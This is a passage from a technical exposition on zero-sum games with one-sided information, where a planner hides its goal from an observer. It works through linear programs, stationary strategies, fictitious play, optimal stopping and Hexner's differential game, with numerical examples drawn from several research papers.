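Pan and colleagues solved both programs for the two-asset grid described earlier, with priors of 0.2 and 0.8 and a deadline of 10 steps. In the solution, the defender gives away some of its secret with its first unit. If asset 0 is real, it puts that unit at asset 0 with probability 0.71. If asset 1 is real, it puts the unit at asset 0 with probability 0.16. The joint probabilities are:

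| | First unit at asset 0 | First unit at asset 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Asset 0 is real** | 0.2 × 0.71 = 0.142 | 0.2 × 0.29 = 0.058 |
| **Asset 1 is real** | 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128 | 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.672 |
| **Total** | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| **Traveller's belief in asset 0** | 0.53 | 0.08 |

This is a splitting of the prior, like the planner's on the second graph, and 0.53 is the belief that leaves the traveller indifferent at the junction where it chooses an asset. If the traveller's belief in asset 0 is b at that junction, the defender averages 1 − 20b if the traveller goes to asset 0 and 29b − 25 if it goes to asset 1. The traveller chooses the asset with the lower defender payoff. That lower payoff is highest when the two are equal, at b = 0.53, where it is about −9.6. If the traveller arrived with its original belief of 0.2, it would go to asset 1 and the defender would average −19.2.

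The defender of asset 0 puts its first unit at the decoy in 29% of cases, which makes a first unit at asset 0 less revealing. If it never did so and nothing else changed, a first unit at asset 0 would raise the belief to 0.2/0.328, or about 0.61. The traveller would then strictly prefer asset 0, and the defender's average at the junction would drop to about −11.2.

The value of the game is −16.68, compared with −20.6 under full information, which is the 19% gain reported earlier. Under full information, the defender places a unit at the real asset on every step of a shortest path (6 steps for asset 0 and 4 for asset 1), then incurs the penalty of 25 when the traveller arrives. Pan and colleagues also replaced each player's equilibrium strategy with several others while keeping the opponent's fixed, and none did better.

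### How the program grows

For each history, the defender's program has one ℓ and a z for every combination of real asset and placement, so two assets need five variables per history. It also has one flow constraint per asset and one value constraint per available move. These numbers are small, but the number of histories isn't. Each step multiplies it by up to

(moves) × (assets) × (nodes where a move might lead).

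If moves are deterministic and every node has four exits, two assets give 8 branches per step and up to 8¹⁰ histories (about 1.07 billion) after 10 steps. Grid edges and routes that end early greatly reduce this number, but each extra step still multiplies it. Pan and colleagues correctly conclude that the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, although their printed bound omits the exponent, which should be the number of steps. For a fixed horizon, the size of the linear program grows only polynomially with the number of nodes, moves and assets. They call the method efficient mainly because it solves the game in one pass, without iterating between beliefs and strategies. They test it only on the small grid and don't report running times.

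The planner's game has an additional problem because its tree is infinite without a deadline. Rostobaya and colleagues consider even the tree of routes that finish in finite time too large to solve directly on a big graph, so they looked for a construction that avoids it.

### Leaving out the uninformed player's moves

*LP formulation of asymmetric zero-sum stochastic games* (Li and Shamma, 2014) reduces the size of the linear program for games where the informed player alone controls how the state changes. In these games, the informed player has an optimal strategy that ignores the uninformed player's past actions, because those actions reveal no private information and don't affect the state. The program therefore needs variables only for histories of the informed player's own actions.

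If the planner has three moves at every node and the observer chooses between two goals, then before the tenth step there are 6⁹, or about 10 million, histories of both sides' actions, but only 3⁹ = 19,683 histories of the planner's moves alone. Each of the observer's options still appears as one value constraint, so the program grows linearly with the number of options, though it still grows exponentially with the horizon.

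The allocation game has the required structure because the planner holds the secret and the observer's placements don't change the route, so the four-node program had no variables for the observer's earlier actions. The observer sees each edge before placing its units, so the planner's program needs a separate L for each edge instead of one for each history. Pan and colleagues' game lacks the required structure because the traveller controls its own position and the defender has to respond to it. Histories in their game must therefore include both sides' moves.

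Li and colleagues extended the method to the uninformed player. The size of their program for that player also grows linearly with the number of that player's actions, but the program has to follow every sequence of states as well as the informed player's actions. They tested both programs on a three-stage game in which an administrator knows whether a computer system is vulnerable and an attacker doesn't. Each program gave a value of −3.4698. Solving both sides separately is a useful check on the code, because a mistake in either program will usually make the values differ.

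*Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (2017) gives linear programs for approximately optimal strategies in games that have no last stage and discount later payoffs. Discounting suits a repeated contest better than a single journey, where a unit of defence placed late does as much harm as one placed early.

### Leaving out the history

*Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (Ang, Chan and colleagues, 2017) removed the exponential growth by restricting the observer to stationary strategies, which depend only on the planner's current node. At each step of the game, the planner moves to a neighbouring node while the observer picks a target to protect. The planner never sees which target the observer picked. It loses d per step, plus an extra q whenever the observer protects the planner's real target.

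Let f(i, s) be the probability that the observer protects target i when the planner is at node s, and let V(i, s) be what a planner bound for i still has to lose from there. Apart from a fixed bonus for reaching the target, the program maximizes the sum of prior × V(i, start), subject to

V(i, s) ≤ d + q f(i, s) + V(i, j)

for every target i and every road from s to j, with V(i, i) = 0. It has one V and one f for each pair of target and node, so its size is polynomial in the size of the graph, however long the journey.

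The dual's variables are the joint probabilities that the planner is bound for i and takes the road from s to j. They behave like flows, since what enters a node has to leave it. Against a stationary observer, each type of planner only needs a shortest path, where leaving node s adds d + q f(i, s) to the length, so the planner can't gain from a more complicated strategy. The program therefore never overstates what the observer can guarantee. Ang and colleagues leave open whether an observer with memory could do better. They expect stationary strategies to be at least a good approximation, because the planner's position already reveals much about its intentions.

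In the allocation game, a memory can definitely help. Take these one-way roads and two equally likely goals:

| Road | Length |
|---|---|
| Start to M, start to N | 3 each |
| M to goal 1, N to goal 2 | 1 each |
| M to P, N to P | 1 each |
| P to Q | 2 |
| Q to goal 1, Q to goal 2 | 1 each |

Both goals are 4 units away, and an observer that follows the progress rule makes the planner lose at least 4 whichever goal it has, so hiding the goal gains the planner nothing. Now suppose the observer's placement can depend only on the road the planner is on. Each type of planner goes to M or N with equal probability. If its goal is next to that junction, it then goes straight to the goal, and otherwise it goes through P and Q. A planner that reaches P from M is heading for goal 2, and one that reaches P from N is heading for goal 1. An observer that forgets how the planner got to P has to guess the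 goal while the planner is on the road to Q, and the average loss falls to 3.5.

The types can separate and then mix again only because the observer forgets the planner's earlier moves. The progress rule prevents this by recording a single number, the planner's closest approach to the likelier goal. On a graph where separated types have no reason to meet again, the stationary program loses much less.

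Ang and colleagues also used the flows to decide which roads to obstruct before the game starts. An exact answer requires a program with a yes-or-no variable for every road, and its running time grew exponentially with the number of targets. Their shortcut solves the stationary program, obstructs the road with the largest total flow, and repeats. On one grid with three roads to obstruct, the observer's expected payoff rose from 30.0 to 40.0 with the shortcut and to 43.3 with the exact program. Over 1,000 random six-by-six grids, the two methods gave similar payoffs. However, the shortcut became slower than the exact program as the number of roads to obstruct increased.

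### When the tree is still too large

If no shorter program fits the game, a player can search a few steps ahead from its current position and estimate the value of later play. *Multi-agent Deception in Attack-Defense Stochastic Game* (Li, 2020) applies this method to a team of guards who know which targets are valuable and an intruder who doesn't. With two guards and five possible moves for each player, every step multiplies the number of branches by 125, so two steps give about 16,000 branches and three give about 2 million. Searching three steps ahead instead of two took roughly 100 times as much computation and raised the guards' payoff by about 2%.

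Sampling cuts the tree further by following only some of the moves. When Li kept only the intruder's most likely moves, up to a total probability of 75%, the search took 20% to 40% as much computation as a full search and performed about as well. Sampling the guards' moves was riskier. When the intruder's strategy differed from the simulated one, the payoff fell from 1.212 to −0.868 with this sampling, but only from 3.45 to 3.3 with a full search.

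Li reports that this search beats a Bayesian Nash equilibrium strategy, but that baseline looked only one step ahead, so the comparison doesn't show that the search beats the game's true equilibrium. The search also assumes that the intruder interprets every move as if the guards were playing honestly. Because it optimizes against this fixed observer, it provides no guarantee against an intruder that knows the guards' method.

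Self-play learning can approximate an equilibrium without solving one enormous linear program. In counterfactual regret minimization, a method from research on poker, the algorithm repeatedly plays both sides and shifts probability towards the moves that would have done better so far. In a two-player zero-sum game where both sides remember what they have seen, the average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. Fictitious play is a simpler method in which each side keeps responding to the other's average past behaviour. Both methods can be stopped early with a usable approximation. On the largest game trees, a neural network can replace the table of probabilities, but the guarantee then depends on how well the network is trained, so the user has to estimate the strategy's exploitability separately.

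## When the observer can commit only once

In the allocation game, an observer that guesses wrong on one edge can guess again on the next. An observer with only one patrol to send gets one guess, and it must choose both when to guess and which goal to name. Bernardini and colleagues modeled this choice as a zero-sum game. Their examples include moving troops from a base to a threatened location.

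Both sides know the prior over goals and a fixed set of routes to each goal. The observer watches every step and commits once, irrevocably, to one goal. The defence fails if that goal is wrong and succeeds with probability q(x) if it is right, where x is the distance the planner still has to travel along its route. The function q never rises as x shrinks, so waiting never improves the chance that a correct choice leads to a successful defence. The observer maximizes the average probability of success and the planner minimizes it. Neither side revises its plan during play, so the planner can't react to the commitment.

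### Speed against accuracy

Bernardini and colleagues solve one example exactly. Two goals are equally likely, and the planner has a short and a long route to each:

| Road | Length |
|---|---|
| Start to S1, start to S2 | 1 each |
| S1 to goal 1, S2 to goal 2 | 2 each |
| Start to P | 2 |
| P to R1, P to R2 | 1 each |
| R1 to goal 1, R2 to goal 2 | 1 each |

The short routes are 3 units long and reveal the goal at the first junction. The long routes are 4 units long, but they share the road to P, so the observer can't tell them apart until the planner reaches R1 or R2.

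Let q(x) = x/4. In each product below, the first number is the probability that the observer names the right goal, and the second is the probability that it is still in time:

| Observer commits | Both types take short routes | Both types take long routes |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 |
| **At S1, S2 or P** | 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| **At R1 or R2** | (not on these routes) | 1 × 1/4 = 1/4 |

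If the planner always takes a short route, the observer should wait for the first junction. If the planner always takes a long route, the observer should commit at the start, while there is plenty of time. The planner concedes 1/2 in both cases. It also concedes 1/2 if one type takes its short route and the other its long one, because the observer then learns the goal at the first junction, with 2 units left. The planner therefore concedes 1/2 with any pure plan.

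That is already better for the planner than announcing the goal. If the observer knew the goal, it would commit to it at the start, and the planner would take the short route and concede 3/4. Even a route that reveals the goal after 1 unit makes the observer lose time.

### Mixing short and long routes

Now let each type take its short route with probability 2/3 and its long route with probability 1/3. The observer's options are worth:

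- 2/3 × 3/8 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/12 if it commits at the start
- 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 5/12 if it waits for the first junction, and guesses if the planner is at P
- 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 5/12 if it commits at S1 or S2 but waits at P until the planner reaches R1 or R2.

The observer can do no better than 5/12. To guarantee that much, it commits at the start with probability 2/3, tossing a fair coin for the goal, and otherwise waits. Either way of waiting will do, provided it also tosses a fair coin if it guesses at P. A planner that takes a short route then concedes

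2/3 × 3/8 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/12,

and one that takes a long route concedes

2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 5/12.

The game's value is 5/12, compared with 3/4 under full information, so hiding the goal lowers it by 1/3, or 44%. A pure plan achieves three quarters of that reduction, and randomizing adds the rest.

Bernardini and colleagues describe the planner's strategy as a random choice between two joint plans, "both types short" and "both types long". But the payoff depends only on each type's own probabilities, so the two types could just as well choose independently.

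### A faster observer

In the second version of the example, q(x) = min(x/3, 1), so a correct guess is certain to succeed if the planner is at least 3 units away. The planner starts at least that far away on every route, so an observer that commits immediately gets exactly 1/2, whichever goal it names and whatever the planner does.

The planner can hold it to 1/2 by always taking a long route, because waiting then gets the observer only 1/3. It doesn't need to randomize, but it may. If it takes the short routes with probability a, waiting is worth

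(2/3)a + (1/3)(1 − a) = (1 + a)/3,

which is at most 1/2 as long as a is at most 1/2. Bernardini and colleagues give the range as 0 < a < 1/2, but both end points qualify as well. At a = 0 the observer strictly prefers to commit at once, and at a = 1/2 it is indifferent. The planner is indifferent between its routes in both cases, because the observer commits before it moves.

The planner stops needing to randomize because the extra unit of a long route no longer costs it anything. With q(x) = x/4, that unit raised the success rate of an early correct guess from 3/4 to 1. More generally, let m be the distance from which a correct guess is certain to succeed, so that q(x) = min(x/m, 1). A smaller m means a faster observer:

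| m | Probability of a short route | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2/3 | 0.417 |
| 3.5 | 3/5 | 0.457 |
| 3 | anything from 0 to 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | anything from 0 to 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The planner mostly hurries when the observer is slow, but has to keep its goal ambiguous when the observer is fast. At m = 2, ever taking a short route would hurt the planner, because the observer could wait until the first junction and still be certain of success.

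### The observer's best response as optimal stopping

On a large map the observer has far too many plans to list. Each plan must name exactly one stopping point on every route and a goal for each stopping point. Suppose routes divide in two at each of five successive junctions. This gives 32 complete routes and 63 partial ones, counting the start and the complete routes, but 458,330 ways to choose the stopping points, not counting the choice of goals.

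Bernardini and colleagues avoid the list by treating the observer's best response as an optimal stopping problem, the problem of choosing when to end a random process so as to get the highest expected reward. The observer watches a route unfold and "stops" by committing. The calculation runs backwards over the partial routes, which they call prefixes:

1. For each prefix, find the observer's belief in each goal. Multiply it by the average of q over the routes the planner might still be taking to that goal. The largest of these products is the value of committing now.
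2. Once the planner has arrived, the value is q(0), which is 0 in the example.
3. For every earlier prefix, the value of waiting is the average of the values one step later, weighted by how likely the planner is to take each step. The value of the prefix is the larger of committing and waiting.
4. In play, commit at the first prefix where committing is worth at least as much as waiting.

If the planner in the example takes short routes 80% of the time and q(x) = x/4, the values at S1 and S2 are 1/2 and the value at P is 1/4. At the start, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.45 and committing is worth 1/2 × (0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.4, so the observer waits. If the planner takes short routes only half the time, waiting is worth 0.375 and committing is worth 0.4375, so the observer commits at once.

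After the first step, the observer's best choice can be to guard the less likely goal, because it may be too late to protect the more likely one. Suppose the observer assigns probability 0.6 to a goal 1 unit away and 0.4 to a goal 3 units away. If guarding the real goal from x units away succeeds with probability q(x) = x/4, then guarding the nearer goal succeeds with probability 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15, and guarding the farther one with probability 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3.

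The observer can work backwards here because the planner's strategy stays fixed during the calculation, so Bayes' rule gives definite beliefs at every prefix.

The planner's best response is simpler. Given the observer's strategy, each type evaluates each of its own routes. For every prefix of a route, it multiplies the probability that the observer commits there to the right goal by the chance that the defence succeeds from there, then adds up these products. It takes the route with the smallest total.

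### Fictitious play

Fictitious play requires only these two best responses. Each side starts with an arbitrary pure strategy. In every later round, each side finds a pure best response to the other's average play so far and adds it to its own average. After t rounds, each of a side's t choices has weight 1/t in that average.

Here is the procedure on the example with q(x) = x/4. To keep it small, both types of planner use the same kind of route, and the observer either commits at the start with a coin toss or waits until it knows the goal. The planner prefers short routes when the observer has committed early more than 2/3 of the time. The observer prefers to commit early when the planner has taken short routes less than 2/3 of the time. Suppose they start with "short" and "wait", and that ties go to "short" and "commit early". The last two columns are what each side's average strategy guarantees:

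| Round | Share of short routes | Share of early commitments | Planner concedes at most | Observer gets at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.438 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.458 | 0.333 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.479 | 0.417 |
| 22 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.443 | 0.409 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.428 | 0.414 |

The shares swing above and below 2/3 as the runs of the same choice get longer, but the swings shrink. The result is the average strategies, not the latest choices, which are always pure and which an opponent could exploit.

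The difference between the last two columns is the duality gap, the sum of the two sides' exploitabilities. It is zero only at an equilibrium. The true value lies between the values in those columns, so the gap bounds the error whenever the run stops. The gap takes little extra computation because each round already requires both best responses.

Researchers in computer security have combined the same two tools. In *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022), an attacker and a defender of a computer network each decide when to act, and fictitious play finds their strategies. The exploitability of those strategies stabilized during the runs. The method was faster than a general-purpose version because it used the structure of optimal stopping. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) gives the defender several stops and the attacker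 two, one to start the intrusion and one to end it. The 2022 model covers only the timing of actions, whereas the observer of a moving planner also has to choose which goal to protect.

### How long it takes

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The rate her proof gives worsens as the number of strategies grows, and is useless for a game with as many as this one. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, up to a constant factor. If so, cutting the gap to a tenth would take about 100 times as many rounds.

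The conjecture is false. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only as fast as t^(−1/3), so a tenfold improvement takes 1,000 times as many rounds. Earlier counterexamples relied on breaking ties unhelpfully, but Wang's game has no ties after the first round. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then found a game for every whole number k ≥ 2 in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k). With k = 4, each player has 20 actions and a tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

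These games show that a large number of rounds is not by itself evidence of accuracy, but they were specially built, so they don't show that fictitious play is slow at guarding goals. Bernardini and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds per problem on one map and 1,000 on the other. They report the observer's reward and the running time, but not the gap.

They also state that the average strategies converge to an equilibrium. Robinson's theorem guarantees only that they approach the set of equilibria, and Moon (2026) proved in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that in some games they never settle on a single equilibrium. In one of his examples, any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 is optimal for one player's first action, and the average keeps swinging across that range. His proof requires every optimal strategy to use every action, so it doesn't cover the faster-observer example, where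 the planner may drop the short routes. This hardly matters to someone who wants a good strategy, since every equilibrium strategy guarantees the same value, but it means that a longer run can end with different probabilities without being more accurate.

### The experiments

Bernardini and colleagues tested the method on an open 30-by-30 grid and on a 256-by-256 map of part of Shanghai with obstacles. They used 2, 3, 4 or 5 goals, placed the start and the goals at random, and ran 200 problems for each map and number of goals. For each goal they generated up to 1,000 routes with Yen's algorithm, which lists routes without loops from the shortest upwards. The probability of success was

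q(x) = min(1, tx/M),

where M is the length of the longest route in the set and t is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Here t measures the observer's speed, and a larger t has the same effect as a smaller m in the table above.

They compared the result with two simpler rules for the observer:

- **Baseline:** commit at the start to the goal that is farthest away.
- **Perimeter:** draw a boundary around each goal at half its distance from the start, and commit to the first goal whose boundary the planner crosses. If it crosses several at once, pick one of them at random.

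Fictitious play gave the observer a clearly higher average reward than either rule, and the advantage grew with the number of goals. The reward rose with t and usually fell with more goals. On the Shanghai map, however, it rose slightly between four goals and five, which they attributed to the map's layout.

The direction of this result is unsurprising, because the observer could have chosen either simple rule in the game, so an exact equilibrium strategy can't guarantee less than they do. The size of the advantage is more useful, since it shows how much the observer loses by using a rule that ignores either the route or the planner's response. Under the perimeter rule, the observer does watch the planner, but the boundary is fixed, and a planner that knows the boundary can choose its route accordingly.

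The average running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of goals on the open grid, and less regularly on the Shanghai map. Larger maps took longer even with the same number of routes, because longer routes have more prefixes. Bernardini and colleagues chose fictitious play partly because, they say, it is often faster than the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, on large problems such as 50-by-50 grids. They don't test the alternative of putting their stopping calculation into a linear program with one unknown per route and one per prefix, which would also avoid listing the observer's plans.

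### What a fixed list of routes leaves out

On an open grid, a thousand routes per goal may not include a single detour. Yen's algorithm finds the shortest routes first, so the list includes detours only if the goal has fewer than a thousand shortest routes. Two random cells of a 30-by-30 grid are about 10 columns and 10 rows apart on average, and a goal at that distance from the start has 184,756 shortest routes. Even a goal 7 columns and 7 rows away has 3,432. Only goals that are close to the start or nearly in line with it have fewer than a thousand.

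The baseline's results are consistent with this and, as Bernardini and colleagues note, don't depend on t. The formula above is exactly independent of t only if even the shortest route to the farthest goal has length M, meaning the list contains no detour to that goal.

Without detours, the planner can still hide its goal by choosing the order of its steps, and on an open grid that may be enough. But it can't travel farther to stay ambiguous, which is the main choice in the four-route example. If the list for that example had contained only the shortest routes, the program would have returned a value of 1/2 and an observer strategy of waiting for S1 or S2. A real planner could then go to P, where the observer would have no instructions. The best the observer could do from there is 1/4, which is half the computed value and less than the 5/12 it could have guaranteed by planning for all four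 routes.

If q is fixed, leaving out some of the planner's routes can only raise the computed value or leave it unchanged, so the reported rewards may be higher than the observer could guarantee against a planner free to go anywhere. In these experiments, however, q depends on M, the length of the longest route on the list. Adding longer routes would raise M and lower the observer's chance of success at every distance where success wasn't already certain, so results from lists of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

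One way to check a solution is to fix the observer's strategy, add a rule for unlisted prefixes, and search the whole map for the planner's best route against it. If the search finds a route that lets the planner concede less, that route can be added to the list and fictitious play run again. The four-route example would need only one added route for each goal.

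## Continuous motion and the time to reveal the goal

A vehicle on open ground has infinitely many routes because it can change its speed and heading at any moment. The observer may be a vehicle too, chasing the planner or trying to reach the target first. Researchers call these contests differential games because differential equations describe the motion. When the planner also controls its speed, its main decision is often when to reveal the goal.

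### Hexner's game

In 1979, G. Hexner analysed a game in which two players move towards a target that only one of them knows. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*, reproduce the solution and use the game as a benchmark. The players move according to

x1′ = A1x1 + B1u1 and x2′ = A2x2 + B2u2,

where x1 and x2 are the states of the planner and the observer (their positions, and their velocities if the vehicles have momentum), u1 and u2 are their controls, and the prime marks a rate of change. The target is at θz. Both players know the vector z, but only the planner knows whether θ is −1 or 1.

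The game ends at a fixed time T. Each player's penalty is its control effort plus its squared distance from the target at time T. The planner minimizes its own penalty minus the observer's, and the observer maximizes this difference. The planner therefore wants to finish closer to the target than the observer without using too much control effort.

The simplest case takes place on a line. The targets are at −1 and 1 and are equally likely, both players start at 0, and the game lasts 1 unit of time. Each player chooses its velocity directly and incurs a penalty of ru² per unit of time for moving at velocity u, where r is 1/4 for the planner and 1 for the observer. At the same speed, the observer's penalty is therefore four times the planner's.

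Suppose a player is 1 unit from a target it knows, with time s left. If it moves at constant speed u, its cost is

ru²s + (1 − us)²,

which is lowest at u = 1/(r + s), where it equals r/(r + s). If the planner announces the target at the start, it pays 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and the observer pays 1/2. The net cost to the planner is −0.3.

If the planner stands still at first, the observer has no reason to leave the midpoint, which is the best position while both targets are equally likely. Once the planner moves, the observer knows the target and sets off too.

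| Planner sets off at | Planner's cost | Observer's cost | Net cost to planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 | −0.300 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.571 | −0.321 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 | −0.333 |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.800 | −0.300 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The planner should wait until halfway through to reveal its goal. It then finishes at 2/3 instead of 0.8, but the observer finishes at 1/3 instead of 1/2. Hiding the goal therefore widens the gap between them from 0.3 to 0.333, which improves the planner's result by 11% of the full-information value.

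### The time of revelation

Waiting forces both players to hurry later. With time s left, each further moment of waiting costs a player r/(r + s)² per unit of time. At the start, this is 0.16 for the planner and 0.25 for the observer, so waiting favours the planner. With a quarter of the time left, the rates are 1 and 0.64, and waiting favours the observer. The rates are equal when

r1/(r1 + s)² = r2/(r2 + s)², which gives s = √(r1r2).

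Here that is √(1/4 × 1) = 1/2.

Hexner's general solution works in the same way. It reduces each player's control to a single number, the target towards which the player appears to be heading. Write m1 and m2 for these apparent targets. Compared with full information, the change in the planner's net cost is the average over θ of

∫ [d1(t)(m1 − θ)² − d2(t)(m2 − θ)²] dt,

where d1 and d2 are the rates at which heading for the wrong place costs each player. On the line, d is r/(r + s)². For other vehicles, it comes from a Riccati equation, the standard tool for steering a linear system at the lowest quadratic cost. The planner heads for the average target until the time t that minimizes

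∫₀ᵗ (d1 − d2) ds,

and then heads for the real one.

The prior doesn't affect when the planner reveals the goal, but it does affect how much the planner saves. If p is the probability of one target, the saving is 4p(1 − p) times the saving at even odds. With a prior of 0.8 for the target at 1, both players first head for 0.6, the average target position, and the planner saves 0.021 instead of 0.033.

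The players' abilities matter much more. In the line game, if the contest lasts less than √(r1r2) and speed is penalized less for the planner than for the observer, the planner should set off at once. If speed is penalized less for the observer, say r1 = 1 and r2 = 1/4, the planner should never reveal its target. Announcing it would give a net cost of 0.3, whereas staying at the midpoint leaves both players 1 unit from the target, for a net cost of 0.

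The planner does not need to randomize. Both types of planner move identically until the time of revelation, and then each heads for its own target. An observer who knows the whole plan, including the time of revelation, still learns nothing about the goal before then. This is like the shared road before a fork, except that the planner decides how long the shared part lasts.

### How the observer should respond

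In equilibrium, the observer heads for the average target as long as the planner does, then follows the planner to the real one. If the observer instead always headed wherever the planner appeared to be heading, a planner bound for 1 could exploit this by heading for −1 until halfway. That would double both players' error compared with heading for the midpoint. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, the planner would gain 0.133 instead of 0.033.

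Ignoring the planner's movements until halfway is no better, since the planner could then go straight to its target while the observer stood still. Solving the equations of Ghimire and colleagues for the line game gives a rule between the two. The observer keeps a guess g, which starts at 0, and adjusts it at the rate

g′ = (m1 − g) × d1(t)/D(t),

where D(t) is what the planner can still gain by hiding from time t onwards. The observer can work out m1 from the planner's velocity. As D(t) falls towards zero, the observer responds more and more strongly to what it sees, and from the time of revelation it matches m1 exactly.

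If the planner heads straight for 1, the observer's guess reaches 0.46 after 0.1 units of time and 0.92 after 0.25. The planner gains only 0.020, because the observer's guess lags only briefly. Feinting towards −1 until halfway also gains it 0.020. No way of moving gains either type of planner more than 0.033, so the observer's rule and the planner's plan form an approximate equilibrium.

### Value as a function of time, position and belief

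Hexner's solution depends on linear motion and quadratic costs. Pierre Cardaliaguet proved in 2007 that a much wider class of differential games with one informed player has a value. His proof assumes that the motion and the costs are bounded and vary smoothly enough, and that both players see every movement.

The theorem also needs Isaacs' condition, which is that, over an instant of play and at a fixed belief, neither player gains by seeing the other's control before choosing its own. The guarding game fails this condition because whoever chooses second wins. The condition holds whenever each player's control contributes separately to the motion and the costs, as in Hexner's game. The players then have no reason to randomize just to be unpredictable, and the planner randomizes only to control what the observer learns.

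The value V(t, x, p) depends on the time, both players' states and the observer's belief. At the end of the game, it is the average final cost over the types. To find it at earlier times, we divide time into short steps and work backwards. Each step has two parts:

1. For every belief, find the planner's lowest cost if its next control reveals nothing. The planner chooses the control that minimizes its cost, and the observer the one that maximizes it.
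2. Replace the resulting curve with its convex envelope, because the planner can also split the belief.

V is therefore always convex in the belief. In Hexner's game, the first part gives a multiple of p(1 − p). Before the time of revelation, the multiplier is negative, so the curve is already convex and the planner reveals nothing. Afterwards, the multiplier is positive, so the curve is concave and the envelope is the straight line between the two certain beliefs. The planner then reveals everything, and does not need to randomize either before or after the time of revelation.

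In other games, the planner may reveal part of its secret at several points. Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2025) report in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* that equilibrium strategies under Isaacs' condition are still mostly pure, with random choices only at certain combinations of time, position and belief. In the repeated games of Aumann and Maschler, by contrast, the informed player needs to reveal information only at the start.

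### The dual game

The backward calculation doesn't give the observer's strategy, because at each step it lets the observer respond to a control the planner has already announced. Finding that strategy requires a separate calculation, the dual game.

As in Li and colleagues' method, the observer keeps a list of the costs it aims to impose on each type, instead of a belief. During play, it subtracts the costs each type would already have incurred. It tries to minimize its largest shortfall on the list at the end. The starting list comes from the line that touches V at the prior, the same kind of line that described the observer's strategies on the plot of cost against belief. In Hexner's game, the list starts with −0.333 for both types.

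Because it relies on this list, the observer can respond safely even to a planner that sets off early or feints.

### How many actions each player mixes

A vehicle has infinitely many possible controls at every moment, but the planner never needs to randomize among more controls than there are types. Ghimire and colleagues prove this by extending the envelope argument for two goals. With three types, the belief has two free dimensions, so the plot of cost against belief is a surface, and the envelope consists of pieces with at most three corners. Each corner is a belief the planner may create, and the planner needs only one control to create it.

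Their bound for the observer is one higher because the observer's list has one free number per type, whereas a belief has one fewer, since its probabilities must add up to 1. The extra action is probably unnecessary. Adding the same amount to every number on the list only shifts the result by that amount, so one of the dimensions doesn't affect how the observer should play. With a single type, the bound allows two actions, although Isaacs' condition guarantees that one is enough.

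These bounds make computation much easier. If each player has U possible controls and the game has K steps, an ordinary game tree has U²ᴷ paths. With two types and 10 steps, the planner's tree needs only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, and the observer's needs at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

The argument requires deterministic motion. If a gust of wind can change the movement the observer sees, the planner can't choose the resulting belief exactly, and the same calculation gives only a lower bound on the planner's cost.

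### When the planner must keep its distance

A planner that can hide its goal by waiting in Hexner's original game may need to randomize in a version where the observer can catch it. *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a rule that the planner receives an infinite penalty if it comes within 0.05 units of the observer, in an arena 2 units wide. In this version, the observer tries to catch the planner if it can, and otherwise to finish closer to the target.

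They proved that this game also has a value and that the value is still convex in the belief. To compute it, they first found the states from which the planner can't escape, then estimated the value everywhere else with a separate neural network for each of 10 time steps. They trained each network on 5,000 sampled states, with 101 beliefs per state.

With the constraint, the planner can no longer simply head for the average target until a fixed time, because the observer may be in the way. Instead, the planner moves around the observer and sometimes chooses at random between two movements. The constraint and the secret together make the non-revealing cost a more irregular function of the belief, so partial revelation can help the planner. In the simulations, the planner tended to hide its target when it was equally far from both targets, and had less reason to do so when it started near one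 of them.

In the plotted comparison with the unconstrained game, the observer has an advantage because it responds to the planner's control as the planner chooses it. When both players used their equilibrium strategies, the observer moved more cautiously. Its strategy was also computed less accurately, because the dual game has one more dimension.

### Testing solvers on a known answer

Hexner's game is a useful test because its exact solution is known. In the benchmark, both vehicles move in a plane and control their acceleration, so the state has eight numbers. The game lasts 1 second. The effort weights in the direction that separates the targets are 0.025 for the planner and 0.1 for the observer.

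Momentum changes the time of revelation. An acceleration applied with time s left moves the final position by an amount proportional to s, so the s in the earlier formula becomes s³/3. If both players weight their squared final distance by 1, the planner should reveal its target when

s³/3 = √(0.025 × 0.1) = 0.05, so s ≈ 0.53.

That is 0.47 seconds into the game, or 0.5 if the players can change their controls only every 0.1 seconds. The football study gives 0.5, but the 2024 paper prints 0.4 with the same effort weights. The difference barely changes the payoff. If both players start at rest midway between the targets and change their controls every 0.1 seconds, the planner's net cost is −0.324 if it reveals its target at 0.4 seconds and −0.331 at 0.5. Waiting until 0.6 seconds does more harm, raising the net cost to −0.283, but that is still much better than the −0.161 from announcing the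 target at the start.

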